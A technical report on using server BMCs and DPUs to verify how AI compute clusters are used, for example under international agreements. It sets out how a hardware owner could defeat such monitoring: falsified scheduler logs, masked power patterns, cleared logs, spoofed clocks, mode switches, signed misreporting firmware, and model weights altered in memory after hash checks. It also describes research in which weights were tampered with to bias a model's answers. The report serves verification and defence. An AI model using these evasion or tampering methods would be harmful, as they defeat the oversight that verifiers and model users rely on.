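One of the largest published tests of BMC monitoring took place on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Summit had 4,626 servers, each with two IBM processors and six NVIDIA V100 GPUs. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) analyzes data from every server for all of 2020. Each server's BMC supplied about 100 power and temperature readings a second, or about 460,000 a second in total.

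The BMCs sent readings over the out-of-band network when values changed. Sixteen collection servers each received data from 288 BMCs and passed it on for storage and analysis. Readings took an average of 4.1 seconds to reach the analysis system, and collecting them did not slow the scientific programs on the hosts.

This approach saves bandwidth, but when a BMC sends nothing, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether a value has stayed the same or the BMC has stopped working. A verifier using this approach would also want each BMC to send a regular signal.

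#### Accuracy and missing data

Each power reading covered only 500 microseconds of every second, and the BMCs had no energy counters. The collection servers added the timestamps an average of 2.5 seconds later. To reduce the effect of these errors, Shin and colleagues grouped the readings into 10-second windows and kept the minimum, maximum, average and spread for each.

They then added up the servers' average power and compared the total with readings from meters on the switchboards that supplied them. The totals differed by 11 percent on average, with the servers' sensors giving the higher figure, but both sets of measurements rose and fell together by about the same amount. BMC readings like these are therefore better evidence of when power use changed than of exactly how much power a server used.

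The record also had gaps. Software problems caused a significant loss of temperature data in the spring and early summer. During one job that used almost the entire machine, data was missing from 24 servers, including all 18 in one cabinet. A verifier would need rules for such gaps, because a prover could otherwise hide what it did during a period by blaming the missing data on a software fault.

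#### What the data could distinguish

The data clearly separated an idle machine from a busy one. Summit drew about 2.5 megawatts when idle, between 5 and 6 on average, and 13 at its peak. A large job could take it from nearly idle to full power in less than half a minute, and GPU temperatures followed within seconds.

Shin and colleagues could also distinguish jobs that mainly used the host processors from jobs that mainly used GPUs. A job's maximum power was strongly related to its size. Most jobs had no large power swings, but in those that did, a cycle of about 200 seconds was common.

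Much of this analysis depended on logs from the job scheduler, the program that assigns work to servers. The logs listed each job's project, user, servers, and start and end times. Under a verification agreement, the prover would control the scheduler and could write false entries. BMC data could help expose some of these, for example by showing that a server drew full power when the log listed no job, but it could not show what the correct entry should have been.

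The study did not test whether power readings could distinguish AI training from other work, and it left a comparison of AI and traditional scientific jobs for later research. Shin, Ellis and colleagues (2022) have since released a dataset of Summit's power and temperature readings that others could use for such tests, though Summit's V100 GPUs are several generations old.

### Storage needs

BMC readings take up little space. If each of 32 servers records 100 readings a second, at eight bytes per reading, the total per day is:

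32 × 100 × 8 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 2.2 gigabytes

One timestamp for each set of 100 readings would add 1 percent to the data volume. A year of data would take up about 0.8 terabytes. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would produce about 860 gigabytes a day.

Compression can reduce the data volume considerably because many readings hardly change from one second to the next. Summit's archive for 2020 took 8.5 terabytes, or about 5 megabytes per server per day, compared with the uncompressed 69 megabytes per server in the example above.

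Storage is therefore unlikely to be the reason for keeping only hourly averages. A prover might have other reasons, since detailed power readings could reveal when it trains models and how efficiently its software runs.

### What the readings leave out

A BMC's ordinary readings do not include program names, model contents or customers' prompts. They also leave out most network traffic. The GB200 list includes the network cards' temperatures but not the amount of data that passes through them. The host processors' PCIe totals are a rough guide to network traffic, because they combine data sent to other servers through a network card with data for local drives.

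Activity readings on newer GPUs somewhat narrow down what the GPUs might be running. They show the use of tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models, and of circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. Heavy 64-bit use would suggest a scientific simulation, since AI models generally use less precise numbers. But training a model and answering questions with it both use tensor cores and can produce heavy NVLink traffic.

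Power patterns might help to tell them apart, since a large training run can make a whole data center's power draw rise and fall in step. Operators already have a reason to remove these swings, which can damage electrical equipment or disturb the grid. Ardestani and colleagues describe software that fills the pauses in training with useless calculations. It removed the swings across a large cluster and slowed the main job by less than 3 percent. A steady power reading is therefore weak evidence that a cluster was not training.

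The same software can make an otherwise idle GB200 draw nearly 800 watts, out of a maximum of about 1,200. It does this by running the tensor cores, so it would probably raise the tensor-core reading too. It hardly uses GPU memory, which could reveal it, but a prover could write a different program that also moved data.

BMC data is more useful for checking a claim that hardware was off or idle than for checking what a busy server was doing. If the readings are genuine, a GPU that stayed near its idle power for a week cannot have done much training in that time. A prover could make idle GPUs look busy by running an ordinary program, but to hide real work it would have to falsify or interrupt the measurements.

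### Weaknesses of ordinary event logs

BMCs also keep a system event log, which lists events such as restarts, power failures and memory errors. Manufacturers designed these logs to help technicians repair servers, and the logs are poor evidence against a server's owner.

The BMC's event log has limited space. One older Intel server board holds 3,276 records and rejects new ones when the log is full. Another Intel board holds 92, and a typical restart adds several. If each restart added five, about 18 restarts would fill an empty log, and the BMC would record nothing more until someone cleared it. Current servers often have more space, but a verifier should check the log's capacity and whether a full log overwrites the oldest records or rejects new ones.

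Administrators can also erase the log. NVIDIA describes one command that clears the log on a BlueField card's BMC and another that sets its capacity, which is 300 lines in NVIDIA's example. Many BMCs add a new entry when someone clears the log, which would alert a verifier but would not restore the missing events.

The BMC's clock is another weakness because it may depend on the host. ManualsLib's *Server Management Functional Specifications*, a manual for an older board, says the host's firmware must send the BMC the time whenever the server starts. If someone changes the time through the operating system, the BMC adopts the new time at the next restart. A prover could use this to give events false dates.

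A reset can also disrupt the clock. On the board described in ManualsLib's *Platform Management*, the clock returns to zero when the management controller resets, and the host's firmware sets it again before the operating system starts. Newer BMCs can usually get the time from a network server instead, but the administrator normally chooses the server.

Finally, the entries usually have no digital signatures. On the Intel board with room for 3,276 records, each one takes 20 bytes, including its timestamp, while a common type of signature takes 64. Without signatures or some other protection, a verifier who receives a copy of the log cannot tell whether someone changed, removed or added entries.

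Sending events off the BMC as they happen would reduce several of these problems. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* for the DGX B300 lists event streaming among the BMC's features. A recorder controlled by the verifier could add its own timestamps, as Summit's collection servers did, and keep its copies even if the prover cleared the original log. The recorder would miss any event that the BMC never sent, so the verifier would still depend on the BMC's firmware and settings.

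## Testing whether the host can interfere with the observer

An outside recorder protects a log only after the BMC or DPU has sent it. Before then, someone with root access to the host may be able to change the log, or the settings and software that produce it. Manufacturers connect BMCs and DPUs to the host and let the host send them commands. A verifier needs to test these connections, because that is the only reliable way to find out which ones are open.

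### Channels between the host and each component

| Channel | Host and BMC | Host and DPU | Possible effect on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local management | IPMI commands over a link inside the server | Configuration commands over PCIe, and the RShim interface | Changed settings, erased logs |
| Firmware updates | The host sends the BMC new firmware | The host sends the card new firmware | False readings from then on |
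| Resets | The host restarts the BMC | The host restarts the card or the whole server | Gaps |
| Memory | On some older chips, the host can reach the BMC's memory | The DPU reads the host's memory, within limits the host sets | Altered or missing data |
| Network ports | The BMC and host may share a port | The DPU's ports carry the host's traffic | Flooding, attempts to log in |

The BMC's link to the host is a particular concern because it often has no password. *PMFault* (Chen and Oswald, 2023) examined a widely used Supermicro motherboard, the X11SSL-CF. Its BMC requires a password for its web page, remote logins and IPMI commands sent over the network. IPMI commands from the host use a separate link, the KCS interface, which requires only root access to the host.

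This design lets administrators reset a lost BMC password over the local link. But a root user on the host can typically also use ordinary IPMI commands to add BMC accounts, restart the BMC and clear its event log, so a BMC with no known flaws can still fail a verifier's test. Some BMCs let an administrator limit what the host can do over this link, and a verifier should ask for that setting.

The X11SSL-CF also had no authentication for firmware upgrades, and its firmware encryption and signing were weak. A host that can replace the BMC's firmware is a more serious problem than one that can clear the log, because the new firmware could report false readings for months.

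The board also lets the BMC share a network port with the host. Some BMCs switch to a shared port automatically when the dedicated port loses its connection, so someone could move the BMC onto the host's network by unplugging the dedicated port's cable.

In 2019, engineers disclosed a flaw (CVE-2019-6260) that let the host read and write the memory of ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 BMC chips in many configurations. Supermicro's current boards use the later AST2600, but a cluster may include older servers with the affected chips.

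RShim is the most powerful local channel on a BlueField card. It lets the host open the card's console, restart the card and load a new operating system onto it. A host with access to RShim could therefore replace a recording program and the operating system it runs on.

### BlueField's operating modes

NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three ways to run a BlueField card.

| Mode | Arm cores | What the host's administrator can do | Default on |
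|---|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | Inactive on the BlueField-3 | Manage the card as an ordinary network card | SuperNICs |
| DPU mode | Active | Reset network interfaces, update firmware, change the mode | DPUs |
| Zero-trust mode | Active | Use the network, but not manage the card | None |

NVIDIA still classifies the host as trusted in DPU mode, so a root user on the host could turn off a recorder by switching the card to NIC mode.

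DPU mode offers some protection at start-up, because the card blocks the host's network access until the virtual switch has loaded its default rules. NVIDIA describes this as part of setting up the switch, so a recording program might start after the block is lifted and miss the first packets. A verifier would want the card to keep blocking the host until the recording program is running.

#### What zero-trust mode restricts

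Zero-trust mode is a stricter version of DPU mode for hosts that the data center does not trust. A cloud provider might use it when renting a whole server to a customer. According to NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with VPC OVN DPU service* (2025), the DPU in this mode appears to the host as an ordinary network card, and the host has no access to the software that manages it. Administrators manage the DPU through its own BMC, over the out-of-band network.

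The mode can block the host from taking ownership of the card's ports, reading its hardware counters, using its tracer (a debugging tool) or RShim, and replacing its firmware. Blocking RShim and firmware changes matters most for keeping a recorder intact. Blocking access to the counters could also help, because a host that can read them might learn how much of its traffic the verifier can measure.

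Operators can apply these restrictions individually, so a verifier should not assume that a card in zero-trust mode has all five. According to the manual page for *mlxprivhost*, the NVIDIA tool that sets them, most take effect immediately, but disabling RShim requires a power cycle. Until then, a card could appear restricted while the host can still load a new operating system onto it.

Zero-trust mode protects the card only from the host. The owner can still turn it off from the card's own operating system.

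#### Who can change the mode

| Source of the command | Between DPU and NIC mode | Zero-trust mode on or off | Can the operator lock it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's command line or start-up menu | Yes, by default | No | Yes |
| DPU's operating system | To NIC mode only | Yes | No |
| DPU's start-up menu | Yes | No | No |
| DPU card's own BMC | Yes | NVIDIA's instructions conflict | No |
| Server's BMC | Yes | No | No |

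According to NVIDIA's summary table, the card's BMC cannot turn on zero-trust mode through Redfish, but the same page lists a Redfish command for doing so. The 2025 deployment guide also relies on Redfish to set up cards in this mode, so the command probably works.

The server's BMC gives the host an indirect way to interfere. If a root user on the host takes over the BMC through its local link, they could use it to switch the DPU to NIC mode, and an operator cannot block that command. The BMC's and DPU's records are therefore less independent of each other than they appear.

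Zero-trust mode may prevent this. NVIDIA does not support switching directly from zero-trust mode to NIC mode, so an administrator must first return the card to ordinary DPU mode and reset the system. But NVIDIA warns that combining NIC mode with the zero-trust restrictions "may lead to undefined behavior", which suggests that the card might not reject a command to switch directly. A verifier should try the direct switch on a spare server.

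The server's power log may not show every mode change either. Haryachyy's mode changes required a complete power-off, but NVIDIA's instructions for changing the mode through the card's own BMC call for two restarts of the Arm cores. A verifier should therefore record the card's restarts as well as the server's.

#### Confirming the setting

An inspector can check the mode from the host, from the card's start-up menu, or through either BMC. NVIDIA's instructions for the start-up menu and the BMCs distinguish only between DPU mode and NIC mode. The host's command-line tool also marks the setting as read-only when the card is in zero-trust mode.

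That leaves the inspector relying on the host for the most important part of the answer, and altered host software could print whatever the prover wanted. The inspector could instead boot the host from a drive with trusted software and try each operation that the card should block. The card's BMC may also report the restrictions through the Redfish setting that turns them on, which would give the inspector a second reading that does not come from the host.

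#### Flaws in the card's own software

Even correct settings may not protect a card with a security flaw. In September 2025, NVIDIA published a bulletin about a flaw in BlueField's management interface (CVE-2025-23256) that could let an attacker with local access change the card's configuration without proper authorization. NVIDIA listed data tampering among the possible results. This would cast doubt on any records from before the operator installed the fix. The verifier should check the card's firmware version against this bulletin and every later one, and record the date of each update.

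### The security record of BMCs

BMCs have a longer and worse security record. In August 2026, HD Moore of the security firm runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. According to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*, Moore is withholding the details until the manufacturers fix them. Many of the flaws require the attacker to log in first, but some smaller ones do not.

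Open-source software has had similar problems. In September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's site, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI, including ways to bypass the login and to gain more privileges than an account should have. A verifier can read OpenBMC's source code, which is an advantage over most manufacturers' software, but would still have to test the version on the servers.

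Attackers have used flaws of this kind outside the laboratory. In June 2025, CISA added CVE-2024-54085, a login bypass in AMI's MegaRAC software, to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Many server makers base their BMC software on MegaRAC. An attacker who bypasses the login might change a BMC's settings without using any listed account, so a clean login history would be weak evidence that nobody had interfered.

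NVIDIA has also tested AMI's BMC firmware, which is common in modern data centers. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws, and the company's researchers developed working attacks for nine of them. Some flaws exposed passwords, and one let an attacker run code on the BMC before logging in. The firmware also lacked several standard defenses against memory errors. AMI has since patched the flaws, but each operator has to install the update.

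NIST's *CVE-2023-25529 Detail* describes a BMC flaw in two of NVIDIA's own AI servers, the DGX H100 and DGX A100. An attacker without an account might obtain a logged-in user's session token by measuring small differences in response times. NIST lists data tampering among the possible effects. Changes made with a stolen token might appear in the log under the real administrator's name.

#### How many BMCs are exposed

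In July 2026, the data-center security firm Lava counted BMCs reachable from the internet through IPMI. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of them gave out password hashes because of a flaw made public in 2013. An attacker can test password guesses against such a hash on another computer, without repeatedly trying to log in to the BMC. NVIDIA's researchers found the same flaw in AMI's firmware.

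| Survey | BMCs found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lava, internet, July 2026 | 36,872 | 24,650 disclosed password hashes |
| runZero, internet, August 2026 | 86,000 | 54% had at least one of the newly disclosed flaws |
| runZero, inside company networks, August 2026 | More than 120,000 | 29% had at least one critical flaw |

These surveys cover servers of all kinds, and AI clusters may be better or worse than average. An operator with thousands of identical servers usually runs the same BMC firmware on most of them. A flaw would therefore affect nearly the whole cluster or almost none of it, so a verifier could learn a lot by examining a few machines in detail.

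### How far a separate management network helps

An operator could reply that many of these attacks need a network connection to the BMC. NVIDIA advises operators to put BMCs on isolated management networks and never expose them to the internet. Following this advice would have kept strangers from reaching the BMCs in the two internet surveys, and it may protect against outside hackers better than any single firmware update.

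A firewall on the management network does much less against an attacker who already controls the host. Chen and Oswald's attack started with root access to the host and needed neither physical access nor the BMC's password. Its commands crossed the motherboard, so a firewall would not have stopped them. Nor would it stop the host from using RShim or sending other commands to a DPU over PCIe.

This is a practical problem for cloud providers that rent out whole servers. In 2019, the security firm Eclypsium described an attack called Cloudborne, in which malicious code remains in a BMC's firmware when the server passes to the next customer, even if the host's operating system is reinstalled. A provider using BMC records to check customers would have to verify or reinstall the BMC firmware before each new rental, or an earlier customer's code could falsify the next customer's record.

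A management network can also help an intruder move from one server to another. runZero's internal survey found tens of thousands of BMCs with critical flaws inside company networks, where an intruder on one machine might be able to reach them. NVIDIA's 2025 guide requires the same administrator password on every DPU's BMC, and its example network connects those BMCs through a single switch without separating them. Anyone who obtained that password could take over every recorder. A verifier should ask for different passwords and network rules that stop the BMCs from contacting one another, although either change might require adapting NVIDIA's setup software.

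Isolation offers almost no protection against the owner, who runs the management network and holds the passwords. It could even make the verifier's job harder if the prover cites security as a reason not to let records leave the network. The parties could agree on a monitored connection that carries records out but accepts no commands.

### How a BMC or DPU can alter the host

The observer can also interfere with the host, which weakens any scheme that treats the two as independent sources of evidence.

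#### What PMFault showed

On the X11SSL-CF, the BMC could reach the chip that regulates the processor's voltage. Chen and Oswald showed that an attacker with root access to the host could take over the BMC and use it to change that voltage. If the voltage is slightly too low, the processor keeps running but makes mistakes in its calculations.

They caused such mistakes inside SGX, an Intel trusted execution environment. SGX attestation covers the protected software and some of the processor's settings. Intel had responded to earlier voltage attacks by disabling a control inside the processor and letting attestation confirm that it was disabled. That fix did not help here because the BMC used a different connection.

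The attestation also did not cover the BMC, whose firmware is on a separate chip, or the jumpers, which are small connectors on the motherboard that link the voltage regulator to the BMC. A server could therefore have produced a valid attestation while a modified BMC corrupted the calculations the attestation was supposed to protect.

The same connection could destroy the processor. Chen and Oswald raised the voltage as high as 2.84 volts, above the specified maximum of 1.52, and permanently disabled the Xeon in their experiment. A prover could blame such a failure for a server being unavailable for inspection, though an owner has simpler ways to break a server.

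Supermicro told Chen and Oswald that the attack does not work on its next generation of boards, which have secure boot for the BMC and filter voltage commands. Intel did not find its own server boards vulnerable. The attack is therefore unlikely to work unchanged on a current AI server, but it is still a good reason to ask which components an attestation covers and to require a separate attestation for the BMC.

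#### Taking over the host from the BMC

NVIDIA's researchers found a more direct route. After taking control of the BMC, they used its remote console to change how the host started and gained access to its operating system without a password. They also turned off secure boot by using the BMC to write to the chip that stores the host's start-up settings. A password on those settings would have blocked one way of turning off secure boot, but apparently not the direct writes to the chip.

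If a verifier installed its own software on the BMC to get trustworthy readings, that software might also be able to take over the prover's server. The prover would have good reason to refuse, or at least to insist on inspecting the software first. The same objection applies to a DPU that can read the host's memory, which may contain model weights and customer data.

#### The Eclypsium and NVIDIA study

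In October 2026, Eclypsium published research with NVIDIA on how such access could affect an AI model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the research as showing that compromised infrastructure could change a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it.

The Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026) describes two examples of altered models. In one, researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium says that such an attack can take less than a minute and that users would not notice it. The company used NVIDIA hardware but says the problem also affects other manufacturers' products.

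The study calls the weakness an "integrity gap". Software may check a model when it loads, but a component with enough privileges can change the copy in memory afterward (International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure and turn chatbots*, 2026). Geller's *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (2026) quotes a passage that includes "management processors, and I/O devices" among the layers that control a running model. Those categories would include BMCs and DPUs.

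Geller calls the host the easiest target, and a prover already controls it. The main lesson for a verifier is that a hash check shows only which model was loaded at the time of the check. A prover could load the declared model, let the verifier check its hash, and then change the weights in memory. To catch this, the verifier would have to repeat the check at unpredictable times or compare the running model's later answers with those of the declared model.

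According to 何, NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew about these scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block them. The protections may block an attack through a PCIe card if the operator has turned them on. But the IOMMU is normally one of these protections, and Argus needs it in passthrough mode, which weakens that protection.

### Isolation checklist

An inspector should run these tests with root access to the host, using trusted software from the inspector's own drive. Tests that replace firmware or change the operating mode belong on a spare server with the same hardware and firmware as the rest of the cluster. During each test, a separate recorder should collect whatever the BMC and DPU send, so the inspector can tell whether the attempted interference left a trace.

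The inspector can test a sample of the servers, provided the prover cannot predict which ones the inspector will choose. If one server in ten has a wrong setting, testing 30 at random will find at least one such server about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). A prover could change the settings back after the inspection, so the verifier should repeat the tests without notice and after every firmware update.

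| Setting to require | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The host can only read from the BMC | From the host, try to add a BMC account and clear the event log | Either attempt succeeds |
| The BMC rejects unauthorized firmware | From the host of a spare server, offer the BMC a harmless image with an invalid signature | The BMC installs it |
| The BMC uses only its dedicated port | Unplug the management cable and search the host's networks for the BMC | The BMC responds on another port |
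| Every BMC has its own password | Try the factory password, then try one server's password on another | A login succeeds |
| IPMI over the network is off | Request an IPMI session from the management network | The BMC responds |
| BMCs cannot contact one another | From one BMC's network port, try to reach the BMCs of other servers | Another BMC responds |
| The DPU has all five zero-trust restrictions | After a power cycle, try each blocked operation from the host | Any operation succeeds |
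| Neither the host nor the server's BMC can disable the DPU | On a spare server, request NIC mode from each, then turn the power off and on | The recorder does not come back |
| The DPU accepts no logins from the host | Try to connect to the card's operating system from the host | The card offers a login |
| The recorder starts before the host's traffic | Restart the server and send marked packets as soon as the network is available | A network tap captures packets that the DPU's record lacks |
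| Every restart leaves a trace | Try to restart the BMC and DPU from the host | Readings stop or restart without a matching entry |
| The BMC cannot send arbitrary voltage commands | Run Chen and Oswald's PMBusDetect tool, and ask the manufacturer how the board filters voltage commands | The tool finds the regulator on the bus and the manufacturer cannot show that the board filters commands |
| Firmware has fixes for known flaws | Compare installed versions with the manufacturers' security bulletins | A version with a known flaw is still in use |

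## Who signs the firmware and holds the keys

Isolation tests show only whether the host can tamper with a BMC or DPU. The device's owner or maker could still make it record false data by installing an authorized update. To judge that risk, a verifier has to know who holds each of the device's keys.

| Key | Purpose | What a dishonest holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware-signing key | Approves software for the device to run | Approve software that misreports |
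| Device identity key | Signs the device's attestations | Attest to firmware that the device is not running |
| Administrator password or login key | Gives access to the settings | Stop the recorder or delete its logs |
| Log-signing key | Signs the records | Sign invented records |

The device identity key normally stays inside the chip, and the maker issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine device. A dishonest maker could issue the same kind of certificate for a key on an ordinary computer, which could then impersonate a genuine device.

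The log-signing key may have much weaker protection. If a recording program on a DPU keeps the key in a file, anyone with root access to the card can copy it and sign false records elsewhere.

### A secure start-up on BlueField

NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes how a secured BlueField card starts. The card runs its first instructions from read-only memory (ROM) inside the chip. NVIDIA's public key is stored outside the chip, and a hash of that key is stored in fuses, which are circuits that a manufacturer can set only once. The ROM code hashes the key, compares the result with the stored hash, and uses the key to check the first code it loads from storage. Each stage checks the next, and if a check fails, the card halts or enters a special state.

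| Stage | Who can sign it | Who can replace it or switch off the check |
|---|---|---|
| ROM code | No signature; fixed at manufacture | Nobody |
| Platform firmware | NVIDIA | The operator can install versions that NVIDIA signed, but cannot switch off the check |
| Operating-system loader | NVIDIA, Microsoft, or the operator after adding a key | The operator |
| Kernel and kernel modules | The same parties | The operator |
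| Logging program | No signature needed by default | Anyone with root access to the card |

An operator cannot write its own platform firmware, but it decides when to update. Without rollback protection, it could also reinstall an older version with known flaws. An inspector can check for this protection by trying to install an old version on a spare card.

The operator gains much more control at the operating-system stage. By default, the card accepts loaders signed by NVIDIA or Microsoft, and Microsoft has signed loaders for many versions of Linux. A prover could therefore probably start a genuine Linux system without the recorder and still pass every signature check.

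The operator can also add its own certificate or replace all the certificates at this stage. It can switch off the check from the card's start-up menu or through the card's BMC. The menu has a password, but NVIDIA publishes the default password. Switching off the check through the BMC takes two restarts of the card's operating system, so it might be detectable from a log of the card's restarts.

None of these changes affects the earlier check on NVIDIA's firmware. A card can run genuine firmware and then load an operating system that the prover has modified. An inspector who queries that operating system for its secure boot status may get a false result.

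### A secure start-up on a BMC

On BMCs, the server maker usually signs the firmware and holds the keys, as NVIDIA does on BlueField. *Secure and Trusted Boot for ASPEED AST2600 BMC* (Engel, 2019) describes a design that IBM's developers added to OpenBMC for the company's Power10 servers.

The server maker writes a public key into the AST2600's one-time memory in the factory. The chip's ROM loads a small first program and checks it against that key. The first program uses a second key to check the main loader, U-Boot, which then checks the Linux kernel and the files it needs to start. If a check fails, the BMC can load a backup copy.

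The first key stays the same for the life of the chip, so the owner always depends on the server maker for the first program. The design allows the second key to pass to the owner, who can then sign the rest of the software. In that version, a small memory chip on the motherboard stores the second key, and someone has to open the case and set a jumper before the BMC can write a new one.

A prover with access to the server could therefore install its own key and sign a modified BMC system. To make this visible, the BMC records the second key and the jumper's position in a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that stores measurements and signs reports of them. A verifier should ask for this report, because U-Boot can also skip its check when the jumper is set.

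Development keys are another risk. Engineers test firmware with a well-known key pair that anyone can use to sign software. The design requires manufacturers to disable the development key for the first program before they sell the server. If a manufacturer forgot, the BMC would accept a first program signed by almost anyone.

Engel's design does not mention rollback protection. Without it, a prover could reinstall older signed firmware that has one of the known BMC flaws and use that flaw to change the record. Some manufacturers do provide this protection. Supermicro's *Security Features Descriptions* lists rollback prevention as part of the company's root of trust. A secure-boot design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-center hardware designs, requires a way to revoke firmware that the maker has already signed.

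The checks in Engel's design end with the kernel and its start-up files, so a logging program stored elsewhere would need its own check. The manufacturer also has to turn on secure boot on the AST2600, so a machine with that chip may run none of these checks.

### Who holds the keys

The table compares three arrangements: BlueField, Amazon's Nitro cards, and a BMC that runs OpenBMC on an AST2600.

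| Holder | BlueField | AWS Nitro | OpenBMC on an AST2600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | NVIDIA: firmware signing and device certificates | Amazon: both | ASPEED: normally neither |
| Firmware supplier | NVIDIA; Microsoft can also sign operating-system loaders | Amazon | Whoever builds the software, often the server maker |
| Server maker | None of the card's signing keys | Amazon, for its own servers | Signing key for the first program, and usually for the rest |
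| Cloud operator | Passwords, log signing, and any operating-system keys it adds | Amazon: all of them | Passwords, log signing, and sometimes the second signing key |
| Tenant | Normally none | None for the card | Normally none |

NVIDIA and the prover, which owns the hardware, each control part of a BlueField DPU. The prover can't change the platform firmware without NVIDIA's help, which gives a verifier some protection. But the prover controls the operating system that the recorder runs on, so the prover can alter the record without changing the firmware.

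Amazon designs the Nitro cards, writes their firmware and runs the data centers. A Nitro card checks the host's start-up firmware before the host's processors can run, and a separate security chip blocks the host from rewriting that firmware. This arrangement is strong for a cloud company that wants to check its tenants, because the tenants hold none of the card's keys.

It is much weaker if a regulator wants to check Amazon itself. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Nitro's design in 2023 and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims about protecting customers from its own staff. The review is useful evidence about customers' privacy, but it did not examine whether Amazon could produce a false record of how it uses its own servers. Amazon also signs attestations for Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that customers can create. These attestations identify the customer's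 software but not the firmware on the Nitro cards.

Each manufacturer or operator compiles and signs its own version of OpenBMC, often with additions, so the public source code does not show what a particular server runs. Engel notes that Facebook, for example, had added signature checks to its version. An operator that also specifies its own servers may hold both signing keys, in which case no outside company could block a false update.

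#### Chinese components

In China, a different set of companies would hold the keys. Huawei makes BMC chips and management software for its own servers, so it can hold the keys of the chip maker, the firmware supplier and the server maker. It has also released BMC code through the open-source project openUBMC, but a verifier would still need to check that this code matches the version on the servers. Alibaba's cloud uses its own card, the CIPU, in a role similar to Nitro's. Other Chinese companies, such as Yusur, sell DPUs to server makers and cloud operators.

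An American verifier in a Chinese data center would have to rely on keys held by companies under Chinese law. A Chinese verifier in an American data center would also have to rely on keys held by a company under the other country's law, in this case NVIDIA. ASPEED, which makes the BMC chips in many Western servers, is Taiwanese, and this could create a further dispute over an agreement between the United States and China.

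In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged location-tracking and remote-shutdown functions in its H20 AI chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence. The suspicion had some political basis, because US lawmakers had proposed requiring exported AI chips to verify their location. The dispute was about GPUs, but closed firmware on a DPU would raise the same question of whether it contains hidden functions, and a denial from the company that holds the signing key cannot settle that question.

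### How attestation works

Secure boot limits which software can run, while attestation shows an outside party which version is running. Attestation starts with measurements, which are hashes of software or settings. Each stage measures the next one before starting it. A TPM combines the measurements in a register that software cannot set directly:

new value = hash(old value followed by the new measurement)

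The final value changes if any stage changes or if the stages start in a different order. Later software can add measurements but cannot restore the expected value without restarting the machine.

Many components send their measurements using a DMTF standard called SPDM, the Security Protocol and Data Model. Converge Digest reports that the BlueField-4 supports attestation through SPDM 1.1. A typical exchange has four steps:

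1. The verifier's software asks for the card's certificates and checks that they lead back to the maker.
2. It sends the card a new random number.
3. The card signs its measurements together with that number and returns them.
4. The verifier's software checks the signature and compares the measurements with reference values, a list of hashes for acceptable firmware.

The random number stops the prover from sending an answer it saved before changing the firmware. In many servers, the BMC sends the request to the card and relays the answer. A compromised BMC could withhold the answer, but it could not change the measurements without invalidating the signature.

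*Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues, 2019) describes Bolted, an early experimental system that lets a tenant who rents whole servers run its own attestation service to check them. A new server stays on an isolated network until its measurements match the tenant's list. The service can also keep checking programs as they run, which would help with the unsigned logging program on a DPU.

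Bolted's checks took little time. *A Secure Cloud with Minimal Provider Trust* (Mosayyebzadeh, Ravago and colleagues, 2019) reports that preparing a server took just over five minutes with attestation and under four without it. Bolted could not check the firmware of network cards and GPUs, because in 2019 there was no standard way to attest it to an outside party. The SPDM standard has since filled much of that gap.

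### What attestation leaves open

Attestation can show which firmware version a DPU runs, but not whether that version records traffic accurately. If the maker signs a version that misreports traffic and adds its hash to the reference values, the attestation will pass. The verifier therefore needs to know where the reference values came from. NVIDIA publishes signed reference values for its network devices, so a verifier who uses them trusts NVIDIA for both the firmware and the values used to check it.

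Bolted had a similar weakness. When a tenant could not replace a server's original firmware, the cloud provider supplied the expected measurements. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues assumed that the provider had rules to stop any one employee from changing both the firmware and the published hashes. Such rules help against a rogue employee, but not when the provider itself is the prover, because its managers could order both changes.

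Most measurements also record software only as it starts, so they miss later changes, just as a hash check on a model misses changes someone later makes to it in memory. Repeated attestation helps only if something measures the running software again.

A valid answer may also come from the wrong device. A prover could keep an unmodified DPU in a spare server and forward the verifier's questions to it. Bolted keeps a register that links each TPM to its server, and a verifier could do the same with DPUs by recording their identity keys during an inspection. Seals would make it harder to move the DPUs afterward.

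A card contains several processors, each with its own firmware. A BlueField's network hardware, Arm cores and BMC could all affect its records, so the verifier should ask for a list of what each measurement covers.

### Reviews, reproducible builds and public release logs

To help others judge whether firmware can be trusted, its maker could let an independent laboratory read the source code, as some makers already do under the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. program. The program publishes review summaries with hashes of the reviewed firmware, so a verifier can compare the published hash with the attested one. Each review covers only one version, though, and reviewers can miss a deliberate fault that looks like a mistake.

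The verifier also needs evidence that the reviewed source code produced the firmware on the device. A reproducible build produces identical bytes whenever someone compiles the same source code with the same tools. Bolted's own firmware had reproducible builds, so tenants could compile it themselves and compare its hash with the one in the attestation.

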